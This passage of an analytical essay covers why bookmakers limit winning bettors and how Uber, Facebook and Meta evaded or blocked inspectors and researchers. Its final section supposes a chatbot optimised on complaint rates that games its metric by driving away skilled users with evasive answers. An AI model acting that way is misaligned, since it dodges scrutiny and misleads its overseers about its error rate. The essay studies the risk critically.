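Now suppose customers stake $1,000,000, of which $50,000 comes from people who win 55% of their bets and the rest from people who win half of theirs. The share of the money staked on losing bets is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.4975.

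| | Everyone accepted | Skilled bettors excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Money staked | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Share on the losing side | 49.75% | 50% |
| Profit | $40,700 | $43,200 |
| Profit as a share of the original turnover | 4.07% | 4.32% |

Excluding the skilled customers, who account for 5% of turnover, raises profit by about 6%, even though the bookmaker corrects no prices. The extra $2,500 is what those customers would have won, 5% of the $50,000 they bet.

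By the same formula, a customer has to win more than 1/(1 + *f*), or 52.4%, of bets at these odds to make money. Someone who wins 51% is better than most, but the bookmaker still earns 2.6 cents on every dollar she stakes and would keep her if it cared only about direct profit.

A firm also doesn't need to be very sure before excluding someone. If a customer wins either 55% or 50% of their bets, excluding the 55% winner saves the firm 5 cents per dollar bet, and excluding the 50% winner loses it 4.55 cents. Exclusion therefore pays on average once the chance that the customer is skilled exceeds about 48%. The firm could be wrong about nearly half of the most doubtful customers it excludes and still not lose money on them, which may be one reason some casual bettors are limited. The threshold rises if ordinary customers are more profitable. Whelan reports that Flutter, the owner of Paddy Power,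 kept 11.8% of stakes in its British and Irish sportsbook business in 2023. At that margin, the threshold would be about 70%.

### When wrong odds cost nothing

Dmochowski splits the bookmaker's profit into three parts. The first is the hold. The second depends on shading (how far the odds differ from the true chances) multiplied by the public's lean (how far its money tilts toward one side). The third depends on whether money tends to be on the losing side for reasons other than a fixed lean, such as what customers know about the result.

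The second part is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. This is why the bookmaker in the tennis example still made its usual 5p per pound from customers who split their money evenly, even though its odds were wrong. Its profit from those customers gave it no sign that the odds were wrong and no reason to correct them.

Dmochowski simulated how often a test based on the bookmaker's profit would detect an error in the odds. The test detected an error of five percentage points 88% of the time if the error was in the direction of the public's lean, but only 6% of the time if it was unrelated to the lean, about as often as the test would raise a false alarm with perfect odds.

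He also tested the theory on 1,139 Major League Baseball games played between May 31 and August 28, 2026, using the shares of money that DraftKings publishes for each side. The bets were on the run line, in which the favorite must win by at least two runs. Customers strongly preferred favorites, whose share of the money was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than the odds implied. But he found no sign that DraftKings had shaded the odds to exploit this. He estimated its profit at 5.20% of stakes, with an uncertainty range of 0.88% to 9.35%. That range includes the hold of 4.39%, so the difference could easily be luck.

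Customers bet more on home teams that were favorites, and those teams also failed more often to win by two runs. Pooling games with home favorites and games with away favorites therefore made it look as if customers tended to bet on losers. In the pooled games, home teams attracted 56.4% of the money when bets on them lost and only 50.6% when those bets won. The pattern disappeared when Dmochowski separated the two groups.

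The study didn't find informed money either, but it had little chance to. In the worked example above, skilled bettors lower the average margin by about half a percentage point. Profit on a single baseball game varied so much (a standard deviation of 74% of the money staked) that reliably detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 200,000 games. The data also include only the bets that DraftKings accepted, and the firm limits some bettors, so the data can't show how those bettors would have bet without limits.

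When the share of money bet on the home team rose, the odds did not move measurably over the following hours. This is consistent with a firm that gives little weight to most of its customers' opinions. But the published shares combine everyone's bets, so they can't show whether the firm responds to a few customers it respects.

### Two explanations for the bookmaker's margin

The economist Hyun Song Shin argued in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) that bookmakers recover what they lose to insiders by setting odds that take a margin from everyone else, as the dealer does in Glosten and Milgrom's model. A year earlier, he had used the same idea in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* to explain why longshots tend to be worse bets than favorites.

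In Whelan's model, a share *z* of bettors know the winner, each of the others is certain that one particular competitor will win, and the bookmaker knows the true chances. Suppose a favorite has a 90% chance of winning, an outsider has a 10% chance, and 5% of the money comes from insiders. If the bookmaker only breaks even, the odds are about 1.08 on the favorite and 8.12 on the outsider. Customers without inside knowledge lose an average of about 2.5p per pound on the favorite and 19p on the outsider. The bookmaker protects itself more on the outsider because an insider's winning bet there would cost it more.

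If the theory were right, researchers could work backward from published odds to estimate what share of the money bet comes from insiders. Whelan gets estimates between 3% and 6% for professional tennis and European soccer, but he argues that they are nearly meaningless. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit on bets, so it treats any profit margin as evidence of insiders. For two evenly matched players, a firm whose implied probabilities add up to 105% will appear to get 5% of its bets by value from insiders, even if it has none. So we can't infer from a bookmaker's margin how much it loses to informed customers, or how much it would save by excluding them.

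Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, gave a different explanation, that bookmakers profit from customers' biases. He studied 19,770 picks by 285 people in an online bookmaker's American football contest during the 2001–02 season. Each entrant paid $250 to compete for cash prizes. They picked teams against a point spread, a head start in points that should make each side about equally likely to win the bet.

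The bookmaker did not choose spreads that divided the picks evenly, as it should have if it had wanted to balance its books. In almost half the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Visiting favorites were especially popular, with 68.2% of the picks in their games, but those picks won only 47.8% of the time. Levitt concluded that bookmakers deliberately made popular teams slightly worse bets. He estimated that this raised gross profit by 23% compared with balanced books, with very little extra risk over a season.

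Levitt's formula is the special case of Dmochowski's in which the money on each side is independent of the result. The two studies disagree about shading, but they cover different sports and kinds of bet, 25 years apart. Levitt also used contest picks rather than real-money bets like those in Dmochowski's data.

Levitt's explanation has a weak point, because the further the bookmaker shades the odds, the better a bet the unpopular side becomes, until anyone who notices can profit. He warned that even a few bettors with that ability could be "financially disastrous", because they could build up large bankrolls or sell their picks. In 21 years of football results, visiting favorites won against the spread only 46.7% of the time, so someone who always bet against them would have won about 53.3% of the time, just above the break-even rate. Levitt found little evidence of skilled individuals in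 the contest, but many entrants dropped out, and he filled in the missing results with simulated coin tosses.

Stake limits relax this constraint. A firm that can limit customers who bet against popular teams can shade its odds further than one that must accept their bets. Suppose 60% of customers would still back a favorite that wins only 45% of the time against the spread. By Levitt's formula, the bookmaker would earn about 7.1% per unit bet, compared with 5% from balanced books. Anyone who bet on the other side would win 55% of the time, so the strategy depends on keeping those customers' stakes small. No study cited here tests whether firms with stricter limits shade more, but they have an incentive to do so and to keep their odds inaccurate deliberately.

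### What a skilled customer's information is worth

So far, excluding a customer who wins has always raised profit, because the calculation held the odds fixed. If the bookmaker corrects its odds after seeing her bet, it may save money on all the bets that follow. Keeping her pays when

expected saving from errors corrected > expected winnings.

The saving from a customer's information should include only what the firm would not have saved without it. If the firm would have found the error an hour later anyway, her information is worth only what the firm saves by finding it an hour sooner.

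Take again the bookmaker that offers 1.90 on each of two tennis players when one of them has a 60% chance of winning. A skilled customer bets £500 on the stronger player and wins £70 on average. Other people will stake £20,000 on the match afterwards. If the bookmaker corrects the odds to about 1.58 and 2.38, it earns 5% of that money however it is divided. If it leaves them at 1.90, the result depends on where the money goes:

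| Other customers' money on the stronger player | Profit rate at the wrong odds | Saving from correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | £760 |
| 50% | 5.0% | nothing |
| 40% | 8.8% | −£760 |

If the other customers lean toward the stronger player, the skilled bettor's information is worth more than ten times what she wins. It would still be worth having if only about £1,850 of bets were to follow. If they split evenly, the firm pays her £70 for information that does nothing for its profit. In the last row the error makes money, as in Levitt's account, and correcting it would be a mistake from the firm's point of view. (The table assumes that the others would stake the same total either way.)

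The first row is probably the most realistic where ordinary customers have some idea of the true chances. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) model customers who bet more when they think the price is further from the truth, so a bookmaker's error attracts money to the winning side. Suppose customers' estimates of a player's chances are spread evenly up to 15 percentage points either side of the truth. A bookmaker that knows the true probability should set its prices 5 points either side of it. If its own estimate is typically off by 3 points, it should widen the gap to 6 points on each side, and even then its profit is 24% lower. If its estimate is off by only 1.5 points, its profit is about 7% lower.

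In this model, the cost of an error to the bookmaker grows roughly with the square of its size, so a customer who reveals one large error is worth much more than one who reveals several small ones. The results assume that the bookmaker has no competitors and that its customers are right on average. If customers are biased, the bookmaker's errors cost it less.

Letting limited customers place tiny bets, as FanDuel does, is a cheaper way to get the information, but it may not work for long. With a £5 maximum, the skilled customer would win only 70p on average, which is little reason to spend an evening studying a match. The firm also can't easily tell a considered £5 bet from a casual one.

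Glosten and Milgrom noticed a related problem in financial markets. When a customer decides not to trade because the spread is too wide, later traders lose the information that the trade would have revealed, and neither the dealer nor the customer takes this into account. They suggested that everyone could be better off if the dealer took losses on some trades and recovered them on others. The dealer would need some monopoly power to do this, because otherwise a competitor who had not taken those losses could undercut the dealer as soon as the trades had revealed the right price.

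A tuned system that sets each customer's limit by the profit from that customer's own bets would miss the value of a skilled bettor's information. The tennis bettor's account shows a £70 loss for the firm, while the £760 she saves it appears in other customers' accounts, with nothing connecting it to her. The system would therefore limit her even when she is worth keeping. To avoid this, someone would have to estimate how much her bets saved the firm by improving the odds, and count that amount toward the profit from her account.

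### Why some bookmakers accept winners and others copy them

The condition above helps explain why different bookmakers treat the same customer differently. A firm that takes large amounts of money after its first odds appear has more to gain from correcting those odds early. So does a firm whose customers compare prices carefully, since they will quickly find any error. For both, winners' profits are a research cost. A firm whose customers mostly bet for fun and seldom compare odds gains less from the same information.

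The calculation changes again when bookmakers can copy each other's odds. Suppose one bookmaker accepts the £500 bet and moves its odds to 1.58 and 2.38. A second bookmaker can copy those odds within minutes and get the £760 saving without paying the £70. It would learn nothing more from the skilled customer, so it may as well limit her. To an outsider, its odds will look as accurate as the first bookmaker's.

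Bookmakers' prices are close enough that some firms could plausibly be copying others. Levitt described the point spreads at different firms as nearly identical, and Strumpf found that illegal bookmakers closely followed prices in the distant legal market. Similar prices don't prove copying, since firms may use the same data and arrive at the same prices. But a firm with access to good public odds can copy them, so it doesn't need its own experts.

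This arrangement works only while somebody else keeps learning from skilled bettors. If every firm copied prices and excluded skilled bettors, they would copy one another's mistakes. It also works badly for bets that few firms offer, such as the number of corners in a minor match, because there may be no good price to copy. The firm may then limit informed customers on the bets it knows least about.

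None of the studies above measures how much a real bookmaker saves by accepting winners, so this remains a theoretical explanation. Some bookmakers do accept them, however. Dorson reports that the betting consultant Dustin Gouker told Massachusetts regulators in September 2025 that the state should make room for more "sportsbooks that take sharp action", meaning bets from skilled customers.

### Exchanges and prediction markets

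A betting exchange matches customers with each other, so the operator doesn't lose money when a skilled customer wins. If one person wants to bet £100 on a tennis player at even money and another wants to bet £100 against her, the exchange holds both stakes, pays the winner and takes a commission, which is the same whoever wins. In Dmochowski's formula, its profit no longer depends on *Q*, so a customer who wins 55% of the time is as valuable as one who wins 45%, and more valuable if he bets more often.

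A betting exchange can charge low commissions because it takes no risk on the result. Levitt mentioned that TradeSports, an early exchange, charged less than 1% of the bet, while ordinary bookmakers at the time almost always charged 10% on losing bets.

Prediction markets work similarly, with contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. People often use them to learn what traders collectively believe. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, modeled this goal together with a bookmaker's goal and found that the two conflict. In the simplest version, the prices of the two sides add up to $1, so there is no built-in margin. The bookmaker can then expect a profit only if its price lies strictly between its own estimate and its customers' average belief.

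Suppose the bookmaker thinks a player has a 60% chance of winning and its customers on average think 50%. If it charges 55 cents for a $1 contract, it expects to earn about 1% of each customer's bankroll. A price of 50 cents would match the customers' average belief, but the bookmaker would expect to earn nothing. If the bookmaker builds in a margin, the price can be even less informative. In one of the paper's examples, everyone's beliefs average 50% but customers fall into two opposed camps, and the most profitable price can be as high as 71 cents.

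Adverse selection still occurs on an exchange, because somebody has to post the offers that informed traders accept. If a person offers to bet against the tennis player at even money, someone who knows that she has a 60% chance of winning may accept. The exchange itself loses nothing, but the person who made the offer is in the same position as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer. If traders are anonymous, he can't refuse experts while accepting everyone else. He has to ask for better odds, learn from the bets he loses, or stop offering.

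The operator's neutrality also has limits. If experts win so quickly that casual customers give up, commissions will eventually fall, and the operator may want fewer experts. An operator that also trades on its own exchange, or owns a firm that does, has a direct reason to care who wins. By contrast, a maximum position that applied equally to every account would restrict large bets without singling out skilled customers.

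Gouker told the Massachusetts regulators that the best answer to limiting was a combination of exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers willing to take skilled customers. He said people could bet on prediction markets without being limited. This was a consultant's recommendation, not a survey of the markets' rules. It also faced a legal obstacle, because earlier that month the state's attorney general had sued Kalshi, a federally regulated prediction market, for offering what she considered sports betting without following state law.

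He also warned the regulators that if they simply banned limits, bookmakers would probably offer fewer markets, worse odds and smaller promotions. He compared this to Illinois, where some firms had responded to a new tax on each bet by adding a surcharge and others by setting a minimum stake.

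## Software that detected inspectors and misled or blocked them

Bookmakers limit customers who are likely to win. Some companies outside betting have singled people out because of what they might discover. Uber hid its service from city inspectors, and Facebook suspended researchers who were studying its political advertising. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later removed scam advertisements it expected regulators to search for.

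### Uber's Greyball

Uber began offering rides without a permit in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014. On the evening of December 5, a city regulator outside a concert hall booked four rides on the app within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled.

Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify officials and keep them from getting rides. Fortune's *Uber's Greyball Backfire* (2017), drawing on the New York Times investigation that exposed the tool, describes how Uber looked for officials when it entered a new city. The company tracked how people behaved in the app, traced credit cards to institutions linked to the police, and drew restrictive digital boundaries near municipal offices. It could then show suspected officials a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" that didn't exist.

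The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) gives the most detailed figures for a single city. Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts there between December 5 and December 19, 2014, and the city identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. Only three of the account holders requested rides in those two weeks, and Uber blocked 29 requests. According to the Portland Mercury, 26 of those requests, or about 90%, came from one account.

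An official had little chance of working out what was happening, because drivers cancel on ordinary customers too. If drivers cancelled one ride in ten, four cancellations in a row would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 attempts, but one or two would look like bad luck. Even four could have an innocent cause, such as traffic outside the concert hall. The official could have checked by asking someone with an untagged account to order a ride from the same spot, much as a limited bettor asks his wife to try the same bet. The city described the four cancellations in a court filing in 2014, but the explanation became public only in March 2017.

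Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball. It was part of a wider program called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which Uber had created to exclude people it thought were using or targeting its service improperly. That category is broad enough to include both city inspectors and customers who abuse the service.

Five days after the Times story, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, said the company would stop using Greyball against regulators. Uber told Portland that it had removed the last tags there on April 24, 2015, when it began operating legally, and that it would never do anything similar again. The city closed the case in September 2017 without a penalty. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that the city commissioner in charge had found no evidence that the practice continued.

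Portland's method for checking whether the practice had continued is useful beyond this case. On the street, officers posed as customers and ordered rides through the app, so a company that recognized them could send its best drivers. At the airport, they walked up to whichever drivers were in the waiting lot, without using the app. If Uber or its competitor Lyft was favoring officers it recognized, the drivers ordered through the app should have done better than those at the airport.

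Between April 2015 and March 2017, drivers in both places failed inspections at similar rates and for similar reasons, and their ages and lengths of service were similar. Drivers' past ratings would have shown more directly whether Uber was sending its best drivers, but Uber said it kept no historical records of ratings. The city acknowledged that finding no evidence of evasion did not prove there had been none.

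The city asked 60 other American agencies about their experience. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software and four said they had evidence of it. One agency had only the impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Agencies that suspected something may have been more likely to answer, so these numbers are a poor guide to how common the practice was.

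### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) ran a public project, the Ad Observatory, and had been in contact with Facebook for a year, so the company did not need software to find these critics. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which sent the researchers information about the political ads Facebook showed each volunteer. Reporters in several states used the results in stories about the 2020 election.

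In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, along with the project's apps, pages and access to the platform. It announced this itself. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, gave the company's reasons:

- The extension collected usernames, ads, links to profiles and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations, some of which were not public.
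- It gathered data about Facebook users who had never installed it or agreed to take part.
- Its makers had programmed it to evade Facebook's detection systems.
- The researchers had turned down an official dataset on the targeting of ads in the 2020 election, which Facebook considered more comprehensive than theirs.

The consent objection is the most serious, since a volunteer can't give away someone else's privacy. But Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* says the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public and in Facebook's own archive. The explanations of why a person sees an ad are more private, but Facebook shows them to the volunteer, who had agreed to share them. *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (Vincent, 2021) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited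 the project's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". The researchers and their lawyers did not address the charge of evading detection in their public statement that week.

The official dataset was an alternative for some questions, but it could not replace the extension as a check on Facebook, because Facebook chose what went into the dataset. Checking whether Facebook's records were complete required a source the company didn't control, such as the extension, which recorded what appeared on volunteers' screens.

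Clark also said that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, which followed an earlier settlement over the company's handling of personal data. Many readers took this to mean that the order required the suspension. Two days later, Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, told Mark Zuckerberg that it did not. Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports that Facebook had by then clarified that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the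 order.

The timing of the suspension suggests that Facebook's stated reason may have been a pretext. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* (2021), published by the group representing Edelson and McCoy, reports that Facebook suspended their accounts hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had told them to stop collecting data by November 30, 2020, but took no action against their accounts for eight months after that deadline.

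However, Facebook had objected to the extension in the summer of 2020, before its launch and well before January 6. The new research therefore can't have started the dispute, though it may have determined when Facebook acted. The company could have both cared about privacy and been glad to lose a critic. It would give the same public reasons whichever motive it had, so outsiders can't easily judge a rule against scraping (collecting a website's data automatically) when the people who break it are also investigating the company.

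### Meta's searches of its own ad library

Since 2018, Meta has run the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Japanese regulators searched it for scams, such as fake investment offers that used a celebrity's face. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), an investigation first published on December 31, 2025, uses internal documents to describe Meta's response.

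Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both in the library and on the platforms. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were declining, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

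Meta predicted inspectors' questions and deleted scam ads that would have appeared in the answers. Unlike Greyball, it did not identify individual inspectors or show them a different library from everyone else. Because the deleted ads were real scams, their removal also benefited users.

Deleting the ads that regulators' searches find makes those searches overstate the decline in scams. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country, and the regulators' usual searches bring up 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators see scams fall by 100%, though they have fallen by only 5%. Scammers who use words the regulators haven't thought of are unaffected. Meta also carried out a broader crackdown in Japan, so the real decline there was probably larger than in this example, but the search results could no longer be used to measure it.

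Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. Each deletion does remove a scam from the platform. But library searches are a fair guide to the total number of scams only if Meta removes them at about the same rate whether or not regulators are likely to search for them.

Stone also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the library, but it is reliable only if people can report what they see. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads and that its tools for reporting them were inadequate. The findings don't concern the Ad Library,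 and Meta can still contest them.

After Japan, Meta made the tactic part of a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, with lists of likely search terms for each country. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which left out scams that Meta had already blocked. Each new search now triggered another check of the ads it returned, so that Meta could remove any scams its filters had missed. The second check was a sensible safeguard, but it didn't cover ads that nobody searched for. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because regulators might react badly.

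Meta estimated that the alternative, verifying every advertiser, would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at the company, called the search cleanup "regulatory theater". Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

One part of Reuters' account is closer to a tuned system. When Taiwan required verification, Meta blocked unverified advertisers there, but many of them had chosen to advertise in several countries, and Meta's algorithms showed their ads more often in the others. Staff wrote that revenue had been "rerouted" and that "This would go for harm as well". The software moved scams from a place with strict rules to places with weaker ones, apparently without anyone designing it to. Spending an advertiser's budget where ads could still run was enough to cause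 this, even if the software couldn't recognize a regulator.

The same may happen with individual users. An earlier Reuters article, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, because Meta personalizes ads by interest. People who recognize scams and ignore them are best able to report them, but presumably see fewer. Reuters' documents contain no estimate of the size of this effect.

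### How these cases differ from bookmaking

An inspector pays the same fare as any other passenger, so Uber lost no money on the ride. It risked losing its drivers to fines, or losing its right to operate. Edelson and McCoy's extension didn't take money from Facebook either. Both companies' possible losses came later, from a regulator or the public, and could be far larger than what one customer could win from a bookmaker.

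This lowers how sure a company needs to be before it excludes someone. At ordinary odds, excluding a customer becomes profitable for a bookmaker when it is about 48% sure that he is skilled. If a ride earns a company $2 and giving one to an inspector costs it $1,000, blocking a suspect is profitable on average when the chance that he is an inspector is above about 0.2%. A company that considered only this calculation would block hundreds of ordinary people for every official. Uber was much more selective in Portland, where at least 16 of its 17 tags were correct, perhaps because it could identify officials from outside information instead of guessing from how they used the app.

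Concealment also matters more with inspectors than with bettors. Bettors can see when a firm has cut their stakes, but an inspector who learns that a company has blocked her can report it, which may be as damaging as whatever she would have found. Greyball therefore worked only as long as officials mistook its effects for bad luck. Facebook, by contrast, suspended its critics openly, and senators and a regulator criticized the suspension.

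People chose the policy in all three cases. Uber's lawyers approved a tool, Facebook enforced its terms against named researchers, and Meta's staff compiled lists of search terms. Software helped carry out these policies, but no system learned by itself that inspectors were bad for its objective. Meta's staff acted most like such a system, since they improved a metric (scams found per search) without equally improving what it was supposed to measure. Reuters found out because Meta's staff wrote down what they were doing, and Portland could count the blocked rides because Uber had kept records.

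## How an optimizer could learn exclusion from its metric

Exclusion can also arise without a deliberate policy, when a company improves a metric without checking who still uses the product. There may then be no decision to exclude anyone, and the staff may sincerely believe they have made the product better.

### A complaint rate that falls when critics leave

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users who each ask one question a day, and 10% of its answers contain an error. The 2% of users who are skilled notice 90% of the errors they get, while the rest notice 10%. Everyone complains about each error they notice, and the company tracks complaints per answer.

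| | Users | Wrong answers per day | Complaints per day | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 980 | 98 | 1.00% |
| Skilled | 200 | 20 | 18 | 9.00% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 116 | 1.16% |

If the skilled users leave, the complaint rate falls from 1.16% to 1.00%, but the chatbot is wrong as often as before. To get the same drop by fixing errors, the company would have to fix about one in seven, cutting the error rate from 10% to 8.6%. The company can't tell from the complaint rate alone which of the two has happened, so it would have to check a sample of answers itself.

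The size of the effect depends on how many more errors skilled users notice than ordinary users do. If ordinary users noticed half of the errors, the complaint rate would fall only from 5.08% to 5.00%. The effect should therefore be largest for errors that take expertise to see, such as a wrong answer about tax law, and negligible for errors that anyone can spot. Skilled users must also report what they notice. If a lawyer corrects an answer without reporting it, she doesn't raise the complaint rate, so losing her wouldn't lower it.

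### Averages and totals

A complaint rate is an average, and averages improve when the people below them leave. If *n* users give an average rating of *A*, and a user whose rating is *r* leaves, the average changes by

(*A* − *r*) / (*n* − 1).

This is positive whenever *r* is less than *A*. An optimizer scored on the average rating therefore gains by losing any user who rates the product below average, even one who likes it. If the average is 4.3 out of 5, a customer who gives the product a 4 lowers the average.

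If the metric is a total score, losing a user raises it only when that user's net contribution is negative. Suppose the company gives the chatbot one point for each answer that draws no complaint and deducts five for each complaint. An ordinary user contributes an average of 0.94 points per answer and a skilled user 0.46. If the skilled users leave, the total score falls by about 1%, while the average score per answer rises by about 1%. The skilled users would lower the total only if the deduction were more than about ten points per complaint.

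Similarly, the bookmaker's customer who wins 51% of her bets adds to the firm's total profit but lowers its profit margin, which is an average.

A company that maximized only its average user rating would eventually lose nearly everyone. Once the skilled users left, the most critical of those remaining would be below the new average, and their departure would raise it again, until only the most contented were left. This resembles Akerlof's used-car market, except that the most critical users leave instead of the best cars. Real companies also count their users, and none would give up half its customers for better ratings, but a 2% loss is much easier to mistake for normal turnover.

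### Recognizing skill, acting on it and getting the credit

A system whose metric is an average still needs some way to tell which users are skilled, or at least which are likely to complain. Their past complaints provide the evidence. At the rates in the example, a user who has complained about three of her last 20 answers has about a 78% chance of being skilled.

The system also needs far less certainty than a bookmaker, whose threshold for excluding someone was about a 48% chance that they were skilled. If the system is tuned purely to lower its average complaint rate, the threshold is 2%, the share of all users who are skilled. One complaint in 20 answers raises the chance that a user is skilled to only 3.6%, but her expected complaint rate is then 1.29%, above the average of 1.16%. The system would therefore do better without her, although 27 out of 28 such users are ordinary people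 who happened to notice something.

A system can sometimes exclude skilled users without identifying them. If a chatbot stops citing sources for everyone, most users may not care, but the skilled users who used to check those sources may go elsewhere.

The system also needs some action that affects who stays. A bookmaker can reduce the stake it accepts from a customer, but a language model may be able to influence users only through its answers. If it gave evasive or useless answers, some experts would give up. But an academic looking for faults would probably find a bad answer encouraging, and an employee may have to use whatever product the employer bought.

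Finally, training must credit the model for later changes in who uses it. Suppose a useless answer makes a skilled user certain to complain, instead of 9% likely, and gives an even chance that she quits. That adds an expected 0.91 complaints today. If she quits, the company loses a user whose complaint rate was 7.84 percentage points above average. At one question a day, the chance of losing her offsets the added complaints after a little over three weeks. The useless answer may therefore improve the model's score if the company uses next quarter's complaint rate, but it lowers the score if the company counts only how users react to each answer, as Meta did with hearts.

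### How groups of users shrink by themselves

Skilled users may leave without any encouragement. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe each group of users with the same equation:

users next period = users now × retention rate + new arrivals.

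If the rates stay constant, the group's size settles at arrivals / (1 − retention rate). Suppose the chatbot gains 490 ordinary users and 10 skilled users a month, and 95% of each group stay from one month to the next. The groups settle at 9,800 and 200, as in the example above. If errors annoy the skilled users so much that only 80% of them stay, their number settles at 50. The complaint rate falls to 1.04%, three quarters of the way to what it would be without any skilled users.

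The decline can reinforce itself if the company keeps retraining the model on the users who remain, a process called repeated loss minimization. In each round, the company fits the model to do as well as possible on average for its current users, and then some of the worst-served users leave.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest case, a model must choose a single number. Half of the users want −1 and half want 1, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between the model's number and the one they want. Choosing 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. Each round, a share e^(−loss) of users stay. If chance makes the split 51–49 in favor of −1, the choice with the lowest average loss moves to −0.02, which cuts the larger group's loss to 0.96 and raises the smaller group's to 1.04. More of the smaller group leave, and the next split is about 51.1–48.9. The gap grows by about 10% a round at first,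 and eventually the model serves only one group.

They also simulated a classifier that separated two kinds of examples with a straight line. One line worked well for both groups of users, but the best line for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round. In most runs, accuracy for one group dropped quickly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds that group had almost disappeared from the data.

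In their test with real people, the researchers used an autocomplete tool for tweets. They trained versions on different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retype tweets with them, and asked whether the workers would keep using the tool. For the minority dialect, retention was 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that gives more weight to the worst-served users. No workers actually left; the researchers used the survey answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. They also warned that their method can treat an adversary as a neglected minority, since both produce high losses.

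Zhang and colleagues proved that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling, if a larger share always brings a group better treatment and higher retention. They checked this on artificial data and on a standard income dataset, where they simulated departures because it recorded none. In the artificial data, one group could come to dominate even when more newcomers belonged to the other.

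Some common fairness rules, such as giving both groups the same rate of false positives, did not prevent this. Giving both groups the same average loss did, because loss made the simulated users leave. The chatbot's skilled and ordinary users both get errors 10% of the time, so an audit of error rates would find no disparity. But the skilled users notice nine times as many errors. For both groups to notice errors equally often, the chatbot's error rate for skilled users would have to fall to 1.1%.

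*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) keeps the same basic mechanism. It models the population as a mixture of groups that grow if they benefit more from a classifier and shrink if they benefit less, so each deployment changes the mix.

### Why the loop may be weaker for experts

The groups in these models want different things, so serving one better means serving the other worse. An expert and a novice who ask the same question about tax law, though, both want the right answer. They may prefer different tones or lengths, and a deployed model could drift toward the majority's preference on those. But losing the experts doesn't make training favor less correct answers.

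*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a further reason for optimism. In Hardt's model, deployment can change the mix of users in almost any way without changing the best predictor, as long as every type of user remains present. A flexible enough predictor can choose the best output for each kind of input separately, so it doesn't matter how common each kind is. Hashimoto and colleagues' straight line could fit one group better only by fitting the other worse, but a large language model that can distinguish an expert's question from a novice's might serve both.

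This argument requires plenty of data on each type of user, and 50 remaining experts may not supply enough. A model that can tell experts from novices well enough to serve both can also use that ability to treat the experts worse.

The remaining users can also do some of the correcting. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tested how a robot's habit fades after the user who taught it has left and others start correcting it. It made no difference whether the others noticed every violation of their own preferences or only 70% of them. When they noticed 40%, slightly more of the habit remained after four rounds, though with ten runs the difference could have been chance. The difference was clearer, but still small, when the remaining users' corrections were weaker. The ordinary users in the chatbot example notice only 10% of errors, well below any rate in the experiment, and a robot's habit is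 easier to see than a mistake about tax law.

### When a short-sighted learner finds the incentive

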